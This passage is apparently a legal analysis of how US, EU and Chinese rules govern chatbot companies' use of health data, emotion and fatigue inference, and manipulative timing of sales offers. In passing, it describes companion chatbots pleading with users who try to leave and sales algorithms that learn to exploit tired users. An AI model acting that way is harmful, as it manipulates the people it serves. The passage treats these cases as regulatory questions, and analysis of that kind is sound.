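Companies outside HIPAA face legal limits on how they use health data, even if they follow their own privacy policies. Some states have stricter laws, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, can act against both deceptive and unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Johnson (2026) therefore overstates these companies' freedom in *Bill Seeking HIPAA-like Protections for Consumer Health Data Advanced by Senate Committee* by writing that they can do what they like with health data as long as they follow their own privacy policies.

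If OpenAI used the sleep record to target an advertisement while promising not to, the FTC would have a straightforward deception case. The case would be harder if OpenAI had changed its promise first. But the FTC warned AI companies in February 2024 that quietly rewriting their terms to allow new uses of data could be unfair or deceptive, especially if the change applied to data they already held. That warning would matter if OpenAI trained its models on conversations from a period when it promised not to.

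In 2023, the FTC settled three cases about health data and advertising:

| Company | What the FTC alleged | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| GoodRx, which offers discounts on medicines | It sent Facebook, Google and others information about users' medicines and conditions | $1.5 million |
| BetterHelp, which offers online therapy | It gave Facebook, Snapchat and others users' email addresses and information from a health questionnaire | $7.8 million |
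| Premom, an ovulation-tracking app | It shared users' health data with Google and the analytics company AppsFlyer without permission | $100,000, plus $100,000 to two states and the District of Columbia |

GoodRx uploaded the contact details of people who had bought particular medicines so that Facebook could show them health-related advertisements. In the BetterHelp case, the FTC treated an email address as health information because an address from a therapy service revealed that its owner had sought therapy. Premom sent out records of users' actions in the app under descriptive names, and the FTC argued that the names alone revealed facts about fertility. By the same reasoning, a label such as "tired today" could be health information even if the company that received it never saw a sleep reading.

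The settlements barred all three companies from sharing health data for advertising. They show how the FTC interprets the law, but no court ruled on that interpretation. The cases were also about companies passing data to others, whereas a chatbot company with its own advertising system could target a tired user without sending the sleep record to anyone.

### When sharing data counts as a breach

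The FTC brought the GoodRx and Premom cases partly under its Health Breach Notification Rule. It used only its general powers against BetterHelp and Flo, a period-tracking app, although the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *FTC Issues Final Version of Revised Health Breach Notification Rule* lists both as examples of the rule's enforcement.

The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule dates from 2009 and applies to companies outside HIPAA that keep personal health records. In 2021, the FTC said the rule covered most health apps, according to Morrison Foerster's *FTC Issues Final Rule to Expand the Health Breach Notification Rule*. The amended version, the FTC's *Health Breach Notification Rule* (2024), took effect on 29 July 2024. After a breach, a company must notify the people affected, the FTC and sometimes the media.

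Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC Finalizes Expansion of Health Breach Notification Rule's Broad Applicability* (2024) explains that an app commits a breach if it discloses identifiable health data to an advertising platform without the user's authorisation, even if no hacker is involved. Faegre Drinker's *FTC Updates Health Breach Notification Rule* (2024) notes that the rule also covers health information inferred from other data, and gives that year's penalty as $51,744 per violation. At that rate, 1,000 violations could in theory cost a company nearly $52 million, far more than GoodRx paid.

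ChatGPT probably falls under the rule when it holds connected health data, because it collects records from several sources for the user. OpenAI would probably have to report a breach if it passed a user's sleep record to a holiday company without the user's permission. It is less clear that the rule would apply if OpenAI used its own copy of the record to choose which evening to show the user a holiday offer, because no outsider would have acquired the data.

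In September 2025, the FTC also ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI to provide information about companion chatbots, including how the companies make money from users' attention and how they use and share personal information from conversations (FTC, 2025). Its main concern was harm to children and teenagers. The inquiry is a study with no specific law enforcement purpose, so the orders didn't accuse anyone of breaking the law, but the answers could help the FTC find out whether a company times its messages to users' moods.

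### Washington's My Health My Data Act

The *Washington My Health My Data Act* (2023) regulates much of the information that HIPAA leaves out. It exempts information that HIPAA protects, so HIPAA still covers the hospital's copy of the sleep study, while the Washington law covers the copy exported to ChatGPT. OpenAI acknowledges in its health privacy notice that some of this information may be "Consumer Health Data" under Washington and Nevada law.

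Washington's My Health My Data Act protects state residents and anyone whose health data a company collects in the state. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Washington My Health My Data Act* (2023) points out that "collect" includes processing data in any manner, which could extend the law to people who live elsewhere. For example, someone in Ohio might have rights under it if a company analysed their sleep record in Washington. But the Washington Attorney General's Office says the law doesn't cover a company just because it stores data in the state.

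The law defines consumer health data as personal information that identifies someone's past, present or future physical or mental health status. It lists vital signs as an example, so a resting pulse of 63 linked to the user's ChatGPT account almost certainly qualifies. A company may collect this data only with consent for a specified purpose, or as far as necessary to provide something the user requested. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent.

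The law also covers health information that a company infers from other data. The Attorney General's Office gives the example of a shop that assigned customers a "pregnancy prediction score" based on their purchases. A chatbot's guess that the user is exhausted could also qualify, even if it came from messages sent at 1:50 and 6:20 a.m. The message times aren't health data on their own, but they can become health data when the company uses them to infer the user's condition. The Washington State Legislature included "infer" in its definition of "collect", so the company can make the guess only with the user's consent or to provide a service the user requested.

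The law's examples of health status include bodily functions and symptoms, and the Attorney General's Office says that an app that tracks digestion or perspiration collects health data. Sleep seems at least as closely related to health as perspiration, so the law may also cover tiredness after one short night, though a company might argue that this isn't a health status.

The law may cover typing rhythm even before anyone infers tiredness from it, because its definition of biometric data includes keystroke patterns that contain identifying information. Acien and colleagues' fatigue detector, for example, started from a network trained to identify people by their typing.

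A bandit algorithm that learned to favour late-night offers without any sleep data could be harder to regulate. The company could argue that it never used message times to identify anyone's health status, even though the software exploited users' tiredness.

### A message timed by the guess

The law has few rules about messages themselves. One clause bars companies from setting up a virtual boundary around a place that provides in-person health care and using it to send people messages related to their health. The clause covers boundaries up to 2,000 feet from the building. It could stop an advertisement triggered by someone entering a clinic, but not a holiday offer sent to a tired person at home.

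A more useful rule bars a company from using health data for a purpose missing from its privacy policy unless it discloses the new purpose and gets the user's consent. Its consent request must describe "the specific ways" it will use the data. The phrase in OpenAI's notice, "To provide our Services to you", would be a weak basis for timing holiday offers. But if OpenAI asked, "May we use your sleep data to choose when to send you offers?" and the user freely agreed, this law would allow it to do so.

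The law defines a deceptive design as an interface with "the effect of subverting or impairing user autonomy, decision making, or choice". That could reasonably describe many manipulative sales pages, but the law uses the definition only to invalidate consent to the use of health data. This law doesn't forbid a company to use a deceptive design to sell something, such as a holiday.

A company needs separate consent to collect health data and to share it, unless the user has requested a service that requires sharing the data. To sell the data, the company needs a signed authorisation from the user that names the buyer and expires after a year. It can't require users to sign in order to use its service.

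If OpenAI showed a holiday company's advertisement only to tired users and one of them clicked on it, the company could work out that this user was tired. A court would have to decide whether that meant OpenAI had shared health data.

Users can also demand that a company delete their data, usually within 45 days, though deleting backup copies can take up to six months. Disconnecting Apple Health in ChatGPT leaves old conversations in place. But a conversation that identifies the user's health status can contain consumer health data, so the user could ask OpenAI to delete that information too.

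### Who can sue

Every violation of Washington's health-data law counts as an unfair or deceptive act under the state's consumer protection law, so the Attorney General and private individuals can sue. According to Proskauer (2025), individuals can recover their actual losses and legal fees, and a court may triple the damages. But individuals have to show that the violation harmed their business or property, so someone who was only upset by the use of their sleep record might lose.

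Someone who bought the holiday would have a financial loss to point to, but would also have to prove that the timing caused it. In the earlier invented example, offers timed by a poor tiredness detector produced 130 sales per 1,000 offers, compared with 115 at random times. The timing therefore accounts for only about 12 per cent of the sales:

(130 − 115) / 130 ≈ 0.12

Even with perfect timing, which produced 160 sales, the timing would account for 28 per cent of them. A customer with no other evidence would struggle to show that the timing was probably why they bought the holiday. The Attorney General can seek an order to stop the practice without identifying which customers it influenced.

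The first private case under the law began in February 2025, according to WilmerHale's *First Lawsuit Filed Under Washington’s My Health My Data Act* (2025). The plaintiff, Maxwell, alleged that Amazon's software inside other companies' apps had collected data unlawfully. Proskauer reports that the apps included the Weather Channel's, and that the complaint focused on location data that might reveal visits to health services. The case was therefore about collecting and profiting from data, not about using it to choose when to persuade someone.

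### Nevada and California

Nevada's law and most of Washington's took effect on 31 March 2024. National Law Review's *Congratulations, You're a Health Company Now* explains that Nevada leaves enforcement to its attorney general, as does Connecticut, which added similar protections to its general privacy law. Nevada exempts organisations that HIPAA covers, whereas Washington's law exempts only certain information. A hospital's wellness app could therefore be exempt in Nevada but have duties in Washington for data that HIPAA does not cover.

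Nevada also defines health data more narrowly than Washington does, as information that a company uses to identify someone's health status. A company whose sales software used sleep figures only to predict purchases might argue that it had not identified anyone's health status. In Washington, sleep figures that identified the user's health status would count as health data however the company used them.

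California's general privacy law lets people tell large companies to limit how they use sensitive information, including health information. The user has to make the request, whereas Washington State often requires the company to ask first.

From 1 January 2027, a new California law, AB 1979, will also treat "health care chatbots" much like doctors under the state's medical confidentiality law, according to Hunton's *California Law Extends CMIA Protections to Health Care Chatbots*. The confidentiality law forbids healthcare providers to use medical information for marketing, or for anything else unnecessary to a patient's care, without the patient's authorisation. It could therefore prohibit a company from using a person's sleep record to target a holiday offer, even if the company never shared the record.

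AB 1979 applies only if the company markets the chatbot as supporting health services and the chatbot uses people's information for that purpose. A general chatbot that answers medical questions probably doesn't qualify. ChatGPT with Health turned on comes closer to qualifying, because OpenAI says the feature can help people prepare for visits to medical providers.

### Laws on brain data and companion chatbots

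Colorado, California, Montana and Connecticut have passed protections for neural data, meaning information from measuring the nervous system. California's definition includes nerves outside the brain and spinal cord but excludes anything a company infers from non-neural information. It would cover brain activity that a shopping system reads through a cap of electrodes, but probably not heart rate variability from a ring, because the ring measures blood flow and the nerves' effect is inferred from that. Skin conductance is harder to classify because the sensor measures sweat, but sweat glands respond directly to nerves.

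New York's legislature passed a broad health-information bill in January 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it that December. The bill would have required companies to wait at least 24 hours after someone opened an account before asking permission to use their health data for purposes beyond the service requested. The waiting period was fixed and would not have depended on how tired the person was.

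California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, has been in force since January 2026. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise, and must have a procedure for conversations about suicide. Operators who know a user is a minor must also remind that user at least every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

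An early version of SB 243 would also have required operators to take steps against unpredictable rewards that encourage people to keep using a chatbot, but legislators removed that clause before passing the bill. The law has no general ban on manipulating adults, so a companion chatbot could still plead with an adult who was trying to say goodbye.

### Bills in Congress

The Health Information Privacy Reform Act would bring wearables and health apps under rules at least as strict as HIPAA's. HHS would write the rules in consultation with the FTC, and they would include limits on how companies use and disclose data and a right to deletion. A Senate committee approved the bill 22 to 0, but Johnson warns that it may lack the support to pass, and that companies might not have to comply for years if it does.

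*The Senate Rewrote HIPRA* (2026), by the health-data software company Sahha, reports that the Senate committee added a requirement for HHS to regulate how much health information companies may use to train or operate AI models. The committee also removed a requirement for health apps to tell users that HIPAA doesn't protect their data. The new AI rules could limit the overnight data a chatbot receives about a user, depending on how HHS writes them.

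In November, ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* (2026) still listed the committee's July approval as the bill's latest step. Unless both chambers pass the bill before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The article also describes a separate draft bill on federal oversight of medical AI that deals mainly with reviewing and paying for health technology.

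Another proposal would ban the sale of health and location data that people enter into AI systems (Ofonagoro, 2026, *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data*). Such a ban would stop OpenAI from selling a list of tired users, but wouldn't by itself stop the company from using that list to time its own messages.

### Is the influence itself illegal?

Most of these laws regulate what a company does with data. A rule on influence would require companies to treat users fairly when trying to persuade them, even if the users had agreed to share all their data. The closest federal rule is the FTC's general ban on unfair and deceptive practices, which the agency has used against manipulative design. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC claims that it had signed people up for Prime without proper consent and made cancelling difficult.

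The FTC could argue that secretly timing offers for when people are tired is unfair, because users can't easily avoid a tactic they don't know about and the agency can count a small harm to many people as substantial. But harm would be harder to show than in the Amazon case, where customers could point to charges they hadn't agreed to. Tired customers did agree to buy, and many might enjoy what they bought, such as a holiday. The seller would also argue that advertisers have always timed their offers.

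A specific ban on such offers could also be challenged under the First Amendment, which gives truthful advertising some protection. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of pharmacy records to market medicines to doctors, partly because it singled out marketing while allowing many other uses of the same records. The Court suggested that a broader privacy law, like HIPAA, would raise different questions. A law requiring consent for nearly every use of sleep data would therefore probably be easier to defend than one that banned only sales messages timed to follow a bad night's sleep.

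## European and Chinese rules on health data, emotion inference and manipulation

Most of the American rules regulate data but barely address influence, while the European Union regulates both. Its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, limits what a company can do with a sleep record. Its AI Act bans some forms of manipulation and restricts software that infers emotions. China requires companion chatbots to respond when a user is in distress.

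OpenAI excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom when it first launched ChatGPT Health (Verma, 2026, *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Health to Give You Insights Into Your Health*). European law may be part of the reason, but the exclusion doesn't prove that the feature would be illegal there. Suppose OpenAI did offer it in Ireland, and the user with the job offer lived in Dublin.

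### The sleep record under the GDPR

A company needs a legal basis to use any personal data in the EU. Health data also belong to the GDPR's "special categories", which a company can't use unless an exception applies. For a chatbot offered to the public, the only realistic exception is explicit consent. Washington State also lets a company use health data when necessary for a service the user requested, but the GDPR has no such exception for a consumer app. The user must expressly agree to a specific use, be free to refuse, and be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it.

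Under the GDPR's purpose limitation rule, a company can use data only for the purposes it specified when it collected them, or for compatible ones. Timing holiday offers has little to do with sleep advice, so OpenAI would need new consent to use the record for that. If the user freely agreed, the GDPR would probably allow it. The user could still object to direct marketing at any time, and OpenAI would have to stop.

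Several weeks of sleep data linked to an account are almost certainly health data, but it is less clear whether one night's data would be. The GDPR defines health data as information related to someone's physical or mental health that reveals something about their health status. In 2015, under an earlier law, European data protection authorities suggested that an app that only counted the steps in a single walk might not be handling health data, but that a record built up over time could count as health data.

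The EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that data are sensitive if someone can deduce sensitive facts from them, in a case where the name of an official's partner could reveal the official's sexual orientation. In a 2023 case involving Meta, it held that the protection for sensitive data applies even if the information is wrong or the company wasn't trying to obtain it. In 2024 it treated online orders for non-prescription medicines as health data, even though some customers might have been buying for someone else.

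The Meta ruling would make it harder for a company to defend a health inference by arguing that its detector was often wrong, or that nobody had planned for its sales software to identify tired people. But a regulator would still have to show that the data revealed something about health. A court might decide that tiredness after one late night doesn't count as health information, especially if the software had only detected that offers sell well at 2 a.m.

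### What the digital omnibus would change

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending several digital laws in a package called the "digital omnibus". A leaked draft would have limited the special categories to data that directly reveal sensitive information, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws*. That would have removed the extra protection from many inferences, such as a guess about someone's sleep from the times of their messages. The Commission dropped the idea before publication. Newman (2025), in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*, reports that Anu Talus, who chaired the board of EU data protection authorities, said she was "quite relieved".

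Other changes are still under negotiation. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed on its position on 21 October 2026. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that a new article would let companies use personal data to develop and operate AI without consent, on the basis of "legitimate interest". This is a company's own reason for using data, which it must weigh against the interests of the people concerned. Companies already rely on legitimate interest to train AI, but lawyers dispute whether this is legal.

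The Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems argues that the new article could legalise personalised advertising without consent if a company used AI for it, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. That risk seems smaller for sleep records, because a company that uses health data needs an exception for sensitive data as well as a legal basis. The omnibus would add an exception for AI, but the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* describes it as narrow and limited to "residual" sensitive data, which probably wouldn't cover a record the user deliberately connected. Anger in someone's voice usually isn't health data, so the change could expose it more.

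The two sides also disagree about pseudonyms. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* reports that the Council kept the current definition of personal data and added a provision on when a person is identifiable. Critics say this would often put user and tracking numbers outside the GDPR. If they are right, an advertising firm that received only "user 48213, tired today" might be able to argue that it held no personal data. None of this is law yet, and KIberblick expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027.

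### The AI Act's bans

The AI Act's first bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and the Commission published guidelines on them two days later. The guidelines aren't binding, and *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that each case needs its own assessment.

The ban on manipulation applies only if the system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

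A holiday offer timed to follow a short night might meet the first condition, because the seller hides the reason for the timing. It would be less likely to meet the others, because the customer can still read the price and, in the earlier invented example, most of the tired buyers would have bought the holiday anyway. Buying an affordable holiday is also unlikely to count as significant harm, though taking out a loan that the customer couldn't repay might. According to ThePrint, the prohibited practices in the guidelines include AI-driven designs that manipulate users into "substantial financial commitments". Harm can also build up over time, so a year of late-night purchases might qualify even though a single purchase would not.

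The ban covers systems that distort behaviour, even if that wasn't their objective. This helps cover software that learns to exploit tired people without being instructed to. But the ban also uses the word "purposefully", and the company could argue that this excludes a technique nobody chose.

Another ban covers systems that are likely to cause significant harm by exploiting people's vulnerabilities, but only vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Tiredness isn't on the list. A severe sleep disorder might count as a disability, but an ordinary short night or a new parent's exhaustion would not. A seller who exploited an old person's confusion late at night could break this rule, but the vulnerability would be due to age.

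The AI Act also bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban doesn't protect customers. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* gives the example of a call centre that uses voice recognition to track its customers' emotions. The ban does cover recruitment and probation periods, according to HCAMag's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*, so an employer couldn't use an office assistant to work out from an applicant's voice whether they were angry.

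Outside work and education, emotion recognition is legal but counts as high-risk. Its makers will have to assess risks, test accuracy, keep automatic logs and allow for human oversight. These requirements were to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems on the market by then are mostly exempt until their makers significantly change the design. A separate duty to tell people when emotion recognition is being used on them has applied since August 2026.

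The amendment also lets companies process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A developer could use this exception to check whether software that infers emotion from typing wrongly classifies signs of a neurological disease as anger.

### Anger is an emotion, but fatigue is not

The rules on emotion recognition depend on what counts as an emotion and what the system infers it from. The AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one intended to identify or infer emotions or intentions from biometric data. The act's recitals (introductory notes) give examples such as happiness, anger, excitement and contempt, and exclude physical states "such as pain or fatigue". According to Inside Privacy, the guidelines give the example of a system that detects when a professional pilot or driver is tired and suggests a break.

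That exclusion applies whatever the reason for detecting fatigue. Lawmakers wanted to allow safety equipment that warns lorry drivers who are falling asleep, but a system that detects tired customers in order to sell them something is also outside the definition.

The AI Act defines biometric data as data that come from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The GDPR's definition also requires that the data allow or confirm the person's identification. Because the AI Act doesn't require this, a pulse reading can qualify as biometric data under the Act even if it couldn't distinguish one user from another.

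The Commission's guidelines treat the way someone types as biometric data, but not the content of what they write. Inferring anger from hard, fast typing therefore counts as emotion recognition, but inferring it from the sentence "I am furious with my landlord" does not. The table shows whether inferences from different kinds of evidence count. The entry for pulse is an interpretation of the definition.

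| Evidence | Software infers "angry" | Software infers "tired" |
|---|---|---|
| Sound of the voice | Emotion recognition | Not emotion recognition |
| Typing rhythm | Emotion recognition | Not emotion recognition |
| Pulse from a watch | Probably emotion recognition | Not emotion recognition |
| Words in a message | Not emotion recognition | Not emotion recognition |

This leaves out wording, the evidence that chatbots use best. In the tests described earlier, language models detected frustration far more readily from wording than from tone of voice. A company could therefore build a fairly good detector of upset customers from their messages alone, without having to give the notice or meet the high-risk duties.

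The recital doesn't mention stress, which could count as either an emotion or a physical state. A company that called a low HRV reading "poor recovery" could stay outside the definition, while one that called it "anxiety" would probably fall within it. Some products that infer physical states would be covered because they also infer emotions. For example, Hume AI's voice analysis scores both frustration and tiredness from one sentence, so it would be covered even without the tiredness score.

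### Three cases in Dublin

The first case is a voice assistant that detects anger. If someone talks to it at home, the company may detect anger but has to tell the user that the assistant infers emotions from their voice. From December 2027, the duties for high-risk systems would also apply. If an employer used the assistant to monitor staff, the ban on inferring emotions at work would normally apply. A general voice model is harder to classify because the legal definition of an emotion recognition system depends on the system's purpose. A model that follows pauses and pace only to decide when to speak, as OpenAI describes its own, might respond differently to an angry voice without legally being an emotion recognition system.

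Suppose a chatbot linked to a user's watch detects that the user slept for four hours. The AI Act's rules on emotion recognition don't apply because fatigue is a physical state, so the GDPR becomes the main protection. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* makes the general point that a practice the AI Act permits may still be unlawful under the GDPR. Because fatigue is a physical state, it is also more likely to be health data. Anger is less likely to be health data, but the AI Act covers it when a system infers it from a voice, so the two laws partly make up for each other's gaps.

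In the last case, a company times a sales message to reach the user when they are angry or have slept too little. If it used the sleep record without consent, it would probably break the GDPR, which allows fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A regulator could act without proving that the timing persuaded anyone. If the company used signs of anger instead, it would need a legal basis for the data but perhaps not explicit consent, and it would have to tell the user about the emotion recognition. The AI Act's bans on manipulation would be a last resort in either case, because they require significant harm.

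EU consumer law could also apply. It treats a sales practice as aggressive if the seller knowingly exploits a misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair the customer's judgement, and this leads the customer to buy something they otherwise would not have. A recent death in the family would be a stronger example than a night of little sleep. This rule isn't limited to a list of vulnerable groups, and it applies regardless of how the seller learned of the circumstance.

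### What China requires of companion chatbots

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide sustained emotional interaction, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Customer service, work assistants and educational tools are exempt unless they provide such interaction. The rules would therefore cover a companion that comforted a user about leaving their friends, but not a chatbot that only helped with a job letter. The firm thinks the rules are unlikely to apply to providers based abroad.

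China's rules on AI companion bots, available in full in Japanese as City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), require providers to promptly identify risks to users' safety while protecting their privacy. If providers discover that a user is having extreme mood swings, they must produce calming messages and encourage the user to seek help. If the user clearly faces a threat to life or health, or a serious financial loss, providers must step in and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) says that platforms must detect emotional distress, which the full text states less directly.

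A provider can't easily avoid these duties by choosing not to monitor its users. It has to file a safety assessment that covers how it identifies users in extreme states, both before launching a service and again if the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Providers also have to watch for signs of excessive dependence, remind users who show these signs that they are talking to an AI, and warn anyone who chats for more than two hours without a break.

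China's rules forbid providers to use psychological manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their lawful rights and interests. They are broader than the EU's ban in that the harm doesn't have to be significant. But a tired user who bought a holiday and enjoyed it might have suffered no harm under either law. The December 2025 draft, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025), did not make harm a condition. It mentioned manipulation by algorithms, misleading information and "emotional traps".

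Providers also can't make it a goal of the service to replace users' social lives, control their psychology or get them addicted. This rule could apply to software that ranks or times messages, because an investigator could check what the software was set to increase. A target of more minutes of conversation might look suspicious, but increasing sales is not among the forbidden goals.

Another rule requires the service to stop promptly when a user asks to leave, and bars it from prolonging the conversation to keep them there. This directly addresses the emotional farewells that researchers found in Western companion apps. A companion that hinted it had one more thing to say would probably break the rule.

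The fines are small. Latham & Watkins put them at 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000) for serious violations or a refusal to correct them, and up to 200,000 yuan if the violation harms someone's life or health. An order to shut down the service would cost a large company much more. ByteDance and Alibaba withdrew user-created agents from their chatbots, Doubao and Qwen, before the rules took effect, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*.

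China's rules share a weakness with the AI Act's list of vulnerabilities. They give special protection to minors and older people, but *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) criticises the use of a single criterion to decide who is vulnerable and proposes adding mental condition. That would protect some adults who are now left out, though it might not cover a healthy person who had slept badly. In September, Chinese authorities proposed further rules for minors that would bar algorithms from encouraging emotional dependence or excessive spending, according to Digital Trends' *China aims a total ban on AI companions*.

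### A duty to notice distress

To find the few users in danger, a provider has to examine everyone's conversations. Suppose a companion service has 100,000 conversations a day, and in 50 of them the user's life is at risk. A detector that catches 90 per cent of these and raises a false alarm in only 1 per cent of the others would produce:

0.90 × 50 = 45 correct alerts

0.01 × 99,950 ≈ 1,000 false alerts

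About 4 per cent of the alerts would be right. If the service contacted someone's family after every alert, roughly 1,000 families a day would get a frightening call for no reason, and some would learn things the user wanted to keep private. The final rules reduce this problem by reserving such calls for clear danger. A user who merely seems upset should get a calming message, which does little harm if the detector is wrong.

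China's draft rules required every provider to be able to recognise users' states, and to assess their emotions and how dependent they were on the service. The final text drops that wording but keeps the duty to identify risks. The authorities seem to have recognised that requiring providers to sense users' states can go too far. A user's words are usually better evidence of a crisis than their pulse, and the final text doesn't require providers to analyse voices or collect data from a watch.

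Under the data rules, providers can't pass conversations to others without the user's consent, unless another law allows it, and they need separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information in those conversations. The draft would have required separate consent for training on any conversation. The final rules don't specifically forbid a provider from reusing its own estimates of users' distress to sell things, though it would have to rely on consent under China's general privacy law and avoid anything that amounted to manipulation. A clearer rule would allow a crisis detector's results to go only to the people and software that respond to emergencies, and require the provider to delete the results soon afterwards.

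A European company that wanted to offer similar help would normally need the user's explicit consent before looking for signs that they may be suicidal, because such a finding is plainly health data. If the company analysed the user's voice for despair, the duties for emotion recognition would apply too. Sales software that had learned to send more of its messages late at night would produce no finding about the user's state of mind, so its owner could argue that neither the health data rules nor the emotion recognition rules applied.
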